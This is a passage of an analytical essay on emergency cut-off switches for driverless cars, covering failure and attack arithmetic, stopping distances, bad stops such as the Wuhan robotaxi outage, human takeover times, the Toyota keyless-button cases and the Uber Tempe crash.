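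The result depends heavily on the assumption that the failures are unrelated. The two units may draw power from the same connector, run the same faulty piece of software or get wet in the same flood. Engineers often represent this with a single number, the share of each unit's failures that also disable the other unit. If *p* is the chance that one unit fails and *β* is that share, then

chance that both fail ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

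The first term covers the shared failures, and the second covers two separate failures that coincide. With *p* at one in 1,000 and *β* at one tenth, the first term is one in 10,000. The second is less than one in a million and hardly matters. The pair fails about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as the rate found by multiplication, and the fleet averages one double failure a year.

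Even if engineers eliminated every failure that the units don't share, the pair would still fail once in 10,000 demands. Reducing shared failures is far more effective. If only 1% of failures were shared, the pair would fail about once in 91,000 demands. Giving each unit its own battery and brake connection therefore improves safety more than making a shared part more reliable. In OpenPodcar2, for example, improving the handle or the electronic stop would not protect the vehicle if the power relay had welded shut.

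These figures estimate how often the switch fails by accident, through water, wear or programming errors. They don't apply when someone causes the failure deliberately. An attacker who finds a flaw in the part that both units share can make it fail on every demand, instead of the one in 10,000 on which it would have failed by chance. The attacker can do this in every car of that model, before anyone presses a button. In those cars, a press will almost certainly fail, however reliable the switch was before the attack.

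Multiplying the two units' chances of accidental failure doesn't give the chance that an attacker defeats both, even when the units share nothing. An attacker who needs three months to defeat the driving computer and another three to defeat the safe-stop controller needs six months for both, so the effort only adds up. The second unit still delays the attacker, and it may force them to learn a completely different kind of hardware. But a manufacturer can't present a one-in-a-million failure rate from its accident analysis as the chance that a stop control fails during an attack.

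Eliot objects to a separate stopping component because an attacker can corrupt it as well as the driving system. This is correct, but he doesn't consider how much harder the separate component might be to corrupt.

### What can be checked in a small unit

The best reply to Eliot is that a small unit without network access can be checked far more thoroughly than a driving computer. Consider a simplified safe-stop controller with 20 internal states and ten on/off inputs, such as the button, the doors and the state of each relay. The inputs have 1,024 combinations, which gives 20,480 cases across the 20 states. A test rig running ten cases a second could test them all in about 34 minutes. A real controller also has to measure speed and handle events in different orders, so testing would take longer but remain manageable.

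Nobody can test a driving computer on every possible input. A black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels has more than 10^30 possible versions, and a self-driving car has several cameras that each take many far larger images every second. Manufacturers have to rely on sampled inputs, simulations and road tests, any of which can miss an input that an attacker has found.

Having no network connection protects the controller at least as much as being small. An attacker would have to reach each car in person, or tamper with the controller in the factory or workshop. Consumer Watchdog mainly feared a simultaneous attack on thousands of cars, which would be hard to carry out by tampering with parked cars one by one. Factory tampering could still affect a whole model, so someone other than the supplier should examine finished controllers.

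The drawback of keeping the controller offline is that repairs need a workshop visit. This is a reason to have the controller do very little, since it is then less likely to need repairs. It is also a reason not to add a camera and software to follow lane markings, even though they would improve the stop.

Eliot warns about a component that stays dormant until someone activates it. A safe-stop controller might go for years without stopping a car, and a hidden defect could persist all that time. Before each trip, the parked car could run a short test in which the relay opens and the controller applies and releases the brakes. This would detect a dead battery or a welded relay, but not malicious behaviour that begins only above a certain speed, so the controller's program has to be short enough for an examiner to read in full.

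The examination also has to cover the wiring between the controller and the brake. Suppose a manufacturer builds a simple, well-tested safe-stop controller that stops the car with the electric parking brake, chosen because it is separate from the main brakes. By 2016, Miller and Valasek could apply an unrepaired Jeep's parking brake through the same kind of attack that had worked on its other functions. If the parking brake in the new car still takes commands from the in-car network, an attacker who controls the network may be able to release it while the controller is applying it. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to give the controller its own wiring to the brake motor and a relay that disconnects the ordinary brake electronics as soon as someone presses the button.

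## Whether a car is safe once its automation is cut off

Suppose a passenger presses the cut-off switch in a car travelling along a motorway at 65 mph (29 metres per second), and the switch works as designed. A relay opens, the driving computer loses control of the brakes and steering, and the car keeps moving with nobody in control. The outcome depends on how far the car travels before it stops and how soon it leaves its lane. Simple physics gives a fair estimate of both.

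### Stopping from 65 mph

A car that slows at a constant rate *a* from a speed *v* takes *v*/*a* seconds and *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car at about 7 metres per second squared, and gentle braking at about 3. If the switch leaves the brakes off and the motor disconnected, only air resistance, rolling resistance and friction in the moving parts slow the car, at perhaps 0.4 metres per second squared.

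| How the car slows | Time to stop | Distance to stop | Sideways drift if the car points 1° off course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking (7 m/s²) | 4 seconds | 60 metres | 1 metre |
| Gentle braking (3 m/s²) | 10 seconds | 140 metres | 2.4 metres |
| Coasting (0.4 m/s²) | 73 seconds | 1,050 metres | 18 metres |

The coasting figures are optimistic because air resistance falls as the car slows, so a real car would roll further than a kilometre. On a 4% downhill slope, gravity pulls the car forward about as strongly as the air and tyres hold it back, so the car would hardly slow. A switch that only cuts the power therefore doesn't stop a car on a fast road within a useful distance.

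### Leaving the lane

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres of space on each side. If it points one degree off course when the steering stops working, it moves sideways by half a metre every second and crosses the line after about 1.8 seconds. An error this small could come from a crosswind, a sloping road surface or a correction the computer was making when the passenger pressed the switch.

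The drift depends on how far the car travels, so braking greatly reduces it. A car that brakes hard on a straight road crosses the line at about 11 metres per second, with a seventh of the kinetic energy it had at the start, and stops only slightly over the line. A coasting car crosses at almost its full speed and keeps going.

Cutting off the automation is much more dangerous on a bend. If the bend has a radius of 500 metres, a car that goes straight on leaves its lane after 30 metres, or about one second. Even with hard braking, the car stops about 3.6 metres off its path, a full lane's width. To stop within 30 metres, it would have to brake at 14 metres per second squared, twice the rate of hard braking.

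A safe-stop controller that held the last steering angle would take the car round the bend. If the road then straightened abruptly, the car would keep turning and leave its lane after about a second. Roads usually straighten gradually after a bend, which gives the car a little longer.

### What the switch must leave working

If a passenger uses the cut-off switch on a fast road, the car still needs brakes that come on without the driving computer and some way to steer until it stops. Brakes alone might be enough on an empty, straight road, but a passenger can't be expected to wait for such a road before using the switch.

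The right braking rate depends on whether the steering works. A driver following at the same speed, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, needs a gap of about 44 metres to avoid a collision if the car in front also brakes hard, but only 6 metres if it brakes gently. Gentle braking is therefore much safer for the traffic behind, but the car has to stay in its lane for ten seconds instead of four. Designers should have the car brake gently if they can keep the steering working. Otherwise, they may have to make it brake hard and accept more rear-end collisions.

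The brake lights and hazard lights must keep working after the switch cuts off the driving computer. A driver approaching at 65 mph needs just over 100 metres to react and stop, and may not see an unlit car stopped in the lane at night from that far away. The passengers also need doors that open and a way to call for help, so the switch should leave these working as well.

These requirements are lower for a slow shuttle. At 20 km/h, braking at 3 metres per second squared stops it in about two seconds and five metres. Over that distance, a heading error of one degree moves it sideways by 9 centimetres, and on a bend with a radius of 50 metres it would leave its path by only 26 centimetres. The shuttle can do without steering for that long, so a brake that engages when the power fails, like the one on OpenPodcar2, the converted mobility scooter, is nearly a complete solution.

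For a shuttle, the greater danger is inside the vehicle, because passengers often stand or sit without seat belts. In February 2020, the control system of a driverless shuttle made by the French company EasyMile braked suddenly at about 7 mph (11 km/h) in Columbus, Ohio, and a passenger fell from their seat. NHTSA then suspended passenger service on the company's shuttles across the United States. At 7 mph, a sudden stop can throw an unrestrained passenger forward at 3 metres per second, the speed of an object that has fallen half a metre. A shuttle's cut-off switch therefore needs to apply the brakes gradually, even though braking harder would stop the vehicle sooner.

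### Injuries from hard braking

Seat belts don't prevent every injury. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* cites workplace-safety data listing at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. Braking at 7 metres per second squared presses a 70 kg person against the belt with a force about equal to the weight of 50 kg. The body can normally take that, but a person who doesn't see it coming has no time to brace.

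The stops had different causes. In one case, a Waymo braked after detecting children in its path, and the test driver needed 175 days off work. The driving system initiated that stop, which may well have been correct. Zoox test drivers said their cars also braked hard in response to false detections, so the system initiated those stops too, but by mistake. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes a third kind, an unexplained braking event in Phoenix that kept a driver off work for more than 150 days.

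The most relevant cases for a cut-off switch are the Zoox shutdowns, in which a fault switched off the automation. One employee said the cars then braked extremely abruptly, even at high speed. If the account is accurate, these test cars brake instead of coasting when they lose their driving computer, which is the better response according to the arithmetic.

Hard braking also endangers people outside the car. In 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox after two of its cars braked suddenly and motorcycles ran into the back of them, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Zoox recalled its cars in 2025 and says it has fixed the defect that led to that recall, but test drivers told TechCrunch that hard braking was still injuring people in July 2026.

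The injury data can't show how dangerous such stops are for passengers, because the data cover only employees, and test drivers spend their working days in cars with unfinished software. The risk per stop is also unknown, because no one has published the number of hard stops that caused no injuries.

### A hundred stopped taxis in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China. Police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause and reported no injuries, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

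Some of the cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Carscoops reported several rear-end collisions and put the number of stopped cars at around 200.

*蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01, relays the account of a passenger named Lu, whose taxi stopped on an elevated road with lorries speeding past on either side. The SOS button didn't connect him to anyone, and calls from the rear screen kept cutting off. After nearly two hours the car drove itself to the side of the road, but Lu didn't dare get out because he didn't know where he could walk. He waited about another hour until the police and an Apollo Go driver arrived.

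Lu's car was stationary for those two hours, so by the usual definition it had reached a minimal risk condition. His experience shows that a stopped car can still be unsafe on a fast road. The car later moved itself without a repair, which suggests that its brakes, steering and sensors had been working.

The cause of the Wuhan stop is disputed. According to NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, a Taiwanese report that cites Nikkei Asia and Reuters, a preliminary inquiry found that Baidu engineers had, without authorisation, ordered moving cars to stop where they were and collect data. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, instead attributes the stop to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered the driving system's minimal risk strategy of stopping on the spot. Baidu had still not disclosed the cause by 5 September,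 according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

Each explanation would matter for a different switch. If engineers could stop a hundred moving cars with one remote shutdown order, an attacker with access to the same channel could too. If the cars stopped because they had lost their connection, a passenger who pressed a network switch on the ring road might have ended up in the middle lane, as Lu did. According to the same commentary, the final draft of a Chinese safety standard, completed in June 2026, requires driving systems to handle a lost connection by themselves. A network switch would be much safer in a car that met this requirement.

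The stop also hurt the industry. China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences and did not authorise robotaxis again until July, according to San Vicente (2026) in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*.

### An ambulance in Austin

A single stopped car can also do harm. After a 2026 shooting in Austin, Texas, that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital, a driverless car stopped in the road and obstructed an ambulance on its way to the scene. Emergency workers had to steer the car out of the way by hand. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the incident, citing an Axios news report.

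Tandon and colleagues treat this as a fallback stop, which the driving system is designed to make when it cannot determine how to continue. That explanation is plausible near an emergency scene, but they worked from public reports rather than the car's own records, so a fault remains possible. Nothing in their account suggests that anyone aboard asked the car to stop.

If a taxi without a steering wheel is in an ambulance's path, a cut-off switch would stop it there and disable the driving system that could have moved it.

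### When a stopped car is still in danger

Tandon and colleagues argue that a minimal risk condition mostly reduces the risk of a collision involving the car itself. It rests on the assumption that everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle, which an ambulance crew in a narrow street can't do. They collected 11 incidents and groups of incidents as evidence. In one from 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets. In another from 2024, cars in Austin pulled over because of severe weather, but some partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

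They propose making driving systems better at dealing with people. A car should recognise police officers and firefighters, understand their gestures and spoken instructions, and accept guidance from remote staff when it can't work out what to do. The car in Austin might then have moved aside when a paramedic waved at it.

The list of incidents shows that bad stops happen, but not how often, because it doesn't count the stops that went well. Two of the 11 entries describe cars that should have stopped and didn't. Some drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires, and one drove away from police officers. The remedy also creates a security risk, because a person in a high-visibility jacket can fool a car that obeys gestures. Nor does the remedy help once an attacker controls the software that interprets the gestures.

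Kröger and Brettin do not regard a minimal risk condition as necessarily safe. They say that stopping in a motorway traffic lane usually carries an unacceptable risk because the other vehicles are moving so much faster. Stopping on the hard shoulder is usually better, but it may still be too risky, and it may become more dangerous as the traffic changes.

The remote operator must then choose between leaving the car where it is, sending it back into traffic and letting it limp to a better place. Moving the car can increase the danger, because the connection may drop halfway, a fault may make the car swerve into the next lane, or the movement may surprise drivers who expected it to stay still. In some situations both staying and moving carry an unacceptable risk.

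Kröger and Brettin propose that a car should perhaps drive only where it could also stop at an acceptable risk, even if it can drive elsewhere. Alternatively, the car could drive a little further, with reduced abilities, to a better place to stop. They also want regulators to specify what should happen after the stop, and manufacturers to add spare equipment and better self-checks so that cars stop less often and need less help afterwards.

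The restriction on where cars may drive is the most demanding of these proposals. If applied strictly, it could bar driverless cars from long bridges, tunnels and ring roads without a hard shoulder. But it would also do the most to make a cut-off switch safe to use, since a passenger could press it anywhere on the route and the car would not stop in a place the designers had judged unacceptable.

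The two researchers didn't measure any risks, and the risk levels in their illustrations are invented. They developed decision diagrams for five of their nearly 30 reasons for a stop, in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, and considered only private cars. They note that a hard shoulder may not have room for several stopped vehicles, a problem that a hundred taxis stopping at once would make much worse.

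If a cut-off switch keeps the automation off until a technician resets it, the car cannot drive itself slowly to a better place to stop. Lu's taxi, for example, could not have moved out of the traffic if someone had locked its automation off. A car with such a switch needs a second way to move after it has stopped, such as a steering wheel or a hand-held control that moves it at walking pace without the driving computer.

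### A bad stop against a compromised computer

Supporters of a cut-off switch can reply that these incidents are the wrong comparison. Nobody has shown that an attacker controlled the computers in Wuhan, Austin or the test cars, so without the bad stop, the car would usually have gone on driving reasonably well. If an attacker controls the computer, the car may steer into a bridge pier at 65 mph. A car that brakes hard and drifts over the line at 11 metres per second (25 mph) is still in danger, but a crash at that speed involves about a seventh of the energy.

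The reply is sound as far as it goes, and a little arithmetic shows how far. Let *s* be the chance that a blind stop ends in a serious crash, *c* the chance of such a crash if a compromised computer keeps driving, and *p* the chance that the computer really is compromised. If the risk from a healthy computer is small enough to ignore, cutting it off is the safer choice when

*p* × *c* > *s*

Suppose a blind stop goes badly wrong once in 50 times and a compromised computer causes a serious crash half the time. Cutting off the automation is then worthwhile if the chance that the computer is compromised exceeds 4%. These numbers are invented, and the risk of a blind stop in particular depends on the road, ranging from low on a quiet, straight road to high in a busy tunnel.

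An odd noise or an unexpected turn would rarely justify a suspicion as high as 4%, since almost all such events have harmless explanations. There are much stronger grounds for suspicion when a car ignores a stop request and speeds up. The reply therefore supports a cut-off switch as a second step, after a stop request has failed.

It supports only a switch that stops the car. If the brakes stay off, the car crosses the line with about 95% of its original energy, so cutting off the computer helps the passenger very little unless the attacker was about to do something worse.

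The switch also does not protect passengers from an attacker who orders a whole fleet to halt on a ring road, because their cars would already be stopped. If the switch locked the automation off, the police would have to move each of those cars by hand.

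## Whether people would press the switch in time

Even a cut-off switch that works perfectly helps only if the passenger in a compromised car notices that something is wrong, decides that the automation is the cause, finds the control and presses it correctly. With a hand-back switch, the passenger must then drive the car. At 65 mph, the car travels 29 metres for each second these steps take.

### Noticing and judging

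A driverless car that is working properly often does things that look wrong to a passenger. It may brake for a child the passenger can't see, or leave the usual route because a road is closed. Suppose a properly working car does something alarming on one trip in 1,000, and an attacker takes control on one trip in 100 million. Even if every attack began with an alarming manoeuvre, only about one alarmed passenger in 100,000 would be in a compromised car. These numbers are invented, but with any realistic ones, a passenger who waits to see what happens next would probably still be right in most cases. In a real attack, however, waiting uses up the seconds in which pressing the switch would have helped.

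To find out whether the car will respond to a stop request, a passenger has to make one and wait. A longer wait gives better evidence that the car isn't responding, but no legal time limit defines when it has failed to respond. At 65 mph, the car travels another 290 metres during ten seconds of doubt.

Mike Johns noticed that his Waymo was circling a car park and correctly concluded that the car was at fault, but he didn't use the pull-over button in the several minutes he had. A passenger heading for a barrier at motorway speed would not have that long.

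### How long drivers take to take over

Researchers have measured the last step, taking over the driving, in detail. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves until they reach their limits and then ask the driver to take over. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate action. Studies usually detect that action when the driver turns the wheel more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way.

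A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covered 520 takeover cases from 129 studies. Mean takeover times for these cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. At 65 mph, a car travels 79 metres in the average time and 575 metres in the longest.

Much of this spread comes from the situation. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues summarise, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic. In another, with a less urgent request, young drivers who had been reading took 3.6 seconds and older drivers who had been reading took 4.3. Drivers generally respond faster when the danger is more urgent. A minority need far longer than the average, so a system designed for the average driver doesn't give them enough time.

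Takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Even that is slightly longer than a car without steering takes to leave its lane on a motorway bend with a radius of 500 metres.

All these times start with a request from the car. A compromised car may give no warning, so the driver has to notice the danger unaided, and the measured times don't include that step. Drivers who are watching the road can do this. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 video clips of takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary roads. The cars had level 2 assistance, which requires the driver to supervise throughout. The researchers analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was keeping to a lane or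 following another car, and excluded planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the assistance switched off.

The danger continued after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. They compared the time to collision, meaning how soon the two would collide if neither changed speed, in the five seconds before and after that moment. In 78.5% of cases, it reached its lowest value after the assistance switched off. When the driver braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds before it recovered.

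The takeovers didn't necessarily make the cars less safe, because drivers tend to step in when a gap is closing, and the gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect. A hand-back switch therefore has to leave the driver more time than the press itself takes. The dataset includes a clip only when a driver takes over, so it can't show how often drivers fail to step in.

### Passengers who never drive

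Takeover studies provide very little evidence of how quickly a passenger in the back of a robotaxi would react. Their participants can drive, sit at the controls and know that the car may need them. A passenger might be faster because pressing a button takes less skill than steering. But the passenger may have no view of the road, no idea where the button is and no reason to expect an emergency. Any adjustment to the drivers' times to estimate a passenger's would therefore be a guess.

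A sleeping passenger won't press the switch. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that Austin's emergency services recorded 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months in the city. Austin officials said that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025. In Los Angeles, firefighters woke a man who had slept in the car for almost an hour after his six-minute trip ended, although a remote employee had repeatedly tried to wake him through the speakers.

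These counts include only passengers who failed to wake at their destination, so many more probably doze during the ride. The companies don't publish figures, and nobody can calculate a rate from the counts without knowing the number of rides. Still, a passenger who sleeps through repeated calls over the speakers would probably sleep through a wrong turn too.

### The button that needed three seconds

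Drivers of ordinary cars have already had to shut off an out-of-control vehicle, and some had a button for it. On 28 August 2009, Mark Saylor, a 19-year veteran of the California Highway Patrol, was driving a borrowed Lexus near San Diego when it sped off the end of a highway. He and three others died. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011), a floor mat made for a different model had apparently trapped the accelerator pedal.

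The Lexus had a start/stop button instead of a turning key. The button stopped the engine at once when the car was parked, but the driver had to hold it down for up to three seconds when the car was moving, and nothing on the dashboard explained this. The government investigator listed the lack of an instant shutoff as a significant factor, but NHTSA did not establish whether Saylor had pressed the button.

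In July 2007, a Toyota Camry accelerated out of control in California and hit a Honda, killing the Honda's driver. The Camry's driver said he had pressed the power button several times, but he didn't know that he had to hold it down.

Carmakers had added the three-second hold so that an accidental press would not shut off the engine on a motorway. NASA engineers who examined Toyota's cars for the government explained that the hold failed drivers in an emergency because people under stress fall back on the action they have practised most. Owners had practised a short press every time they parked, but in a runaway car a short press did nothing, however often the driver repeated it.

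In December 2011 NHTSA proposed that the button work the same way in a moving car as in a parked one. The driver would have to hold it for half a second, and the engine would have to stop within one second of the start of the press. At 65 mph, a car travels 29 metres in that second and 87 metres during a three-second hold. After the shutdown, only the driver could restart the engine, so that no automatic system could undo the driver's decision.

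NHTSA also considered a separate kill switch, preferably red and in plain view. Ideally, drivers would use it for every stop so that it would be familiar in an emergency. Motorcycles must have an engine stop control on the handlebar. But a separate switch would have added cost and taken time to introduce in cars, and NHTSA could not tell whether drivers would find it easier to use than a standardised start/stop button. In *Panic Stop?*, a commentary on a car website, Schmitt thought a flustered driver might find it confusing to press a start button to stop.

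The evidence for the proposal was thin. NHTSA relied largely on owners' complaints, and admitted that these were not a random sample and that nobody had investigated most of them. Carmakers opposed the rule and accused NHTSA of doing too little research, according to The Safety Record's *Congress Forces NHTSA to Address Keyless Safety Hazards*, published by a vehicle-safety group. The weak data matters less than it would for an expensive rule, because NHTSA expected most cars to need only new software and estimated that preventing one serious injury in three years would cover the cost.

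The rule NHTSA proposed in 2011 was still unfinished thirteen years later. In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to require keyless cars to switch off an idling engine automatically, because people had died of carbon monoxide poisoning after drivers left cars running in garages. By December 2024, NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024) listed the 2011 proposal under this newer purpose, with research continuing and a further proposal planned for summer 2025. It described work on idling times but did not mention the panic stop. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* records that the agency also withdrew a related 2012 proposal, which would have made the brake pedal override a stuck accelerator.

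The Toyota cases suggest a problem with an attractive design for driverless cars, in which a short press of a single button would request a stop and a long press would cut off the automation. This would put the gentler option first. Passengers would use the short press whenever they wanted to get out early, so in an emergency they would probably press the button briefly and repeatedly, as the Camry's driver did, and each press would send another request to the compromised computer.

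Repeated presses of the stop button could count as a command to cut off the automation. An engineering society's recommended practice for keyless cars treats two or three presses in a row as a request to stop the engine. But people also press buttons repeatedly when they are impatient. A separate cut-off control beside the stop button would avoid this confusion, although passengers would never have practised using it. A short demonstration at the start of a first ride might help more than a label.

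### A safety driver in Tempe

Saylor and the Camry's driver knew their cars were out of control, but in Tempe, Arizona, a professional whose job was to watch the car noticed the danger too late. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a four-lane road when it hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. It was the first recorded case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian.

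The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had a working steering wheel and brake pedal. According to preliminary findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car was travelling at 43 mph (69 km/h) when its sensors detected Herzberg, about six seconds and 115 metres before the impact. The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It did not calculate that the car needed to brake hard until 1.3 seconds before the impact.

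Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic stops. It relied on the safety driver, Vasquez, to brake, but had not designed the system to alert her. She turned the wheel less than a second before the impact and braked less than a second after it.

She told the board's investigators that she had been looking at system messages on the centre console. The police found that her phone had been streaming a television programme and that she had looked down 166 times in the 22 minutes before the crash, for nearly seven minutes in total. Her last glance lasted 5.3 seconds, during which the car travelled about 100 metres, and she looked up half a second before the impact.

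In its final report, the safety board said the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and for lacking safeguards against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, and some staff had worried that a lone driver would struggle to stay alert through hours of monotony.

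A warning could have helped only if it came early. At 1.3 seconds before the impact, the car was 25 metres from Herzberg and needed about 27 metres to stop, even if someone braked immediately. If the car had warned Vasquez when it first detected Herzberg, and she had taken over in the average time of 2.72 seconds, she would have had about 63 metres left to brake.

The Uber case shows that someone with a working control, training and a paid duty to watch can still fail to act in time, and a robotaxi passenger has neither the training nor the duty. Nobody had attacked the Uber car, so the case does not show how a cut-off switch would have performed.

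### The case against human rescue

Some engineers conclude that designers shouldn't rely on people at all. In Nautilus' *Your Robot Car Should Ignore You*, Hod Lipson, a professor of mechanical engineering, and the author Melba Kurman object to any system in which the car drives until something goes wrong and then expects a person to step in. They call this split responsibility and warn that each party may assume the other will deal with the problem. Driving is tedious, so people gladly hand over the work and stop paying attention. With less practice, they also become worse drivers, yet they have to take over in the hardest situations.

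Lipson and Kurman use an early Google trial as evidence. In 2012 the company let some employees use self-driving cars for the motorway part of their commute and told them to watch the road the whole time. Cameras in the cars showed that they didn't, and one employee turned round completely to look for a phone charger on the back seat. Google later decided to develop only cars that needed no human intervention.

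Nautilus also describes a Virginia Tech study in which 12 drivers spent about three hours on a test track with software that kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed. With lane keeping on, seven drivers (58%) watched a DVD for part of the trip and three (25%) read. The drivers looked away from the road about a third of the time. However, the researchers had supplied the films and reading material, and had seated a passenger in each car who watched a DVD himself. The study shows how easily people can become distracted, but not how often they do so in their own cars.

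The argument is stronger against a switch that hands control back to the driver than against a button that makes the car stop itself, because taking over requires both attention and recent practice. Google kept a stop button even in its prototype without a steering wheel.

Supporters of a button can also reply that a last resort can be worth having even if it rarely works. Most bus passengers will never use the emergency hammer, and some would fumble if they tried, but that is no reason to remove it. If a switch saves one in six of the passengers who would otherwise be seriously hurt, the other five are no worse off than without it.

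The reply holds only if the manufacturer doesn't weaken other safeguards because the car has a switch. Uber did something similar when it turned off emergency braking and relied on the safety driver. The reply also holds only if nobody blames passengers for failing to press the switch. After the Tempe crash, the safety driver, Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A law that requires a switch should state that passengers have no duty to use it.

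### Joining the links

Even a good switch can fail to prevent harm at several points, and a simple calculation shows how quickly these failures add up. Take all the compromises that would injure someone if nobody intervened. The share in which the switch averts the harm is

*P* = *n* × *t* × *w* × *s*

where *n* is the chance that someone notices the danger and blames the automation, *t* the chance that they then press the right control correctly and in time, *w* the chance that the switch then works despite the attack, and *s* the chance that the resulting stop is safe. Each chance assumes that the steps before it have succeeded.

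Suppose *n* is 0.7, *t* is 0.5, *w* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.8. These values are invented, as nobody has measured any of them for a robotaxi. Their product is 0.168, so the switch would avert the harm in only about 17% of cases, even though each value is at least 0.5.

Perfecting one link has a limited effect on *P*. If the switch never failed, *P* would rise only to 28%. If the passenger always pressed in time and the other values stayed the same, *P* would be 34%.

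The chance that passengers press the switch in time could also vary greatly with the kind of attack. With the values above, they notice and press in time in 35% of cases. If slow and sudden attacks are equally common, that average could combine 65% in attacks that develop slowly, such as a car that keeps driving past its destination, with 5% in attacks that begin with a sudden swerve. The switch would then avert harm in 31% of the slow attacks and about 2% of the sudden ones. An attacker who wanted to hurt people would choose the sudden kind, so a calculation based on ordinary malfunctions would be too optimistic.

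### Weighing the harm from unneeded presses

People will also press the switch when nothing is wrong with the car, and some of the resulting stops will injure someone. If *u* is the number of unneeded presses per trip and *h* the number of serious injuries per unneeded press, these presses cause *u* × *h* serious injuries per trip. Let *r* be the number of serious injuries per trip that compromises would cause without a switch. The switch prevents *P* × *r* of them, so it breaks even when

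*r* = (*u* × *h*) / *P*

If passengers make one unneeded press per 100,000 trips, and one in 10,000 of those presses seriously injures someone, unneeded presses cause one serious injury per billion trips. With *P* at 17%, the switch then prevents more serious injuries than it causes if compromises would otherwise cause more than about six per billion trips.

The table shows how the break-even rate changes with the assumptions. Every value in it is invented.

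| Assumption | Unneeded presses per 100,000 trips | Serious injuries per unneeded press | Share of harm averted | Break-even rate per billion trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 6 |
| Passengers press in time 90% of the time, not 50% | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 3 |
| Ten times as many unneeded presses | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 60 |
| Each press causes a blind stop on a fast road | 1 | 1 in 50 | 17% | 1,200 |

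Much faster reactions by passengers would only about halve the break-even rate, whereas a more dangerous stop multiplies it by 200. In these examples, the car's response to a mistaken press matters far more than how fast people react. One injury in 10,000 presses is plausible only if most unneeded presses lead to an orderly stop or happen at low speed. Only a very high rate of attacks would justify a switch that cut off the steering at 65 mph on the first press.

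The rate of harm from compromises is unknown. It would also be very uneven, because an attacker could strike a whole fleet at once. A single attack that seriously injured 600 people, once in 100 billion trips, would average six serious injuries per billion trips. Years without an attack could therefore make the switch look pointless even if, on average, it prevented about as much harm as it caused.

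The calculation covers only injuries from compromises and from unneeded presses. It leaves out the price of the switch, the traffic delays stopped cars cause, and the benefit to passengers who press because of a fire or a flooded road. Operators could provide *u* and *h* by publishing how often passengers press the stop control and what happens next. Measuring *t* would take a closed-track experiment in which a car appears to misbehave while carrying passengers who don't expect an emergency, with a hidden driver able to stop it.
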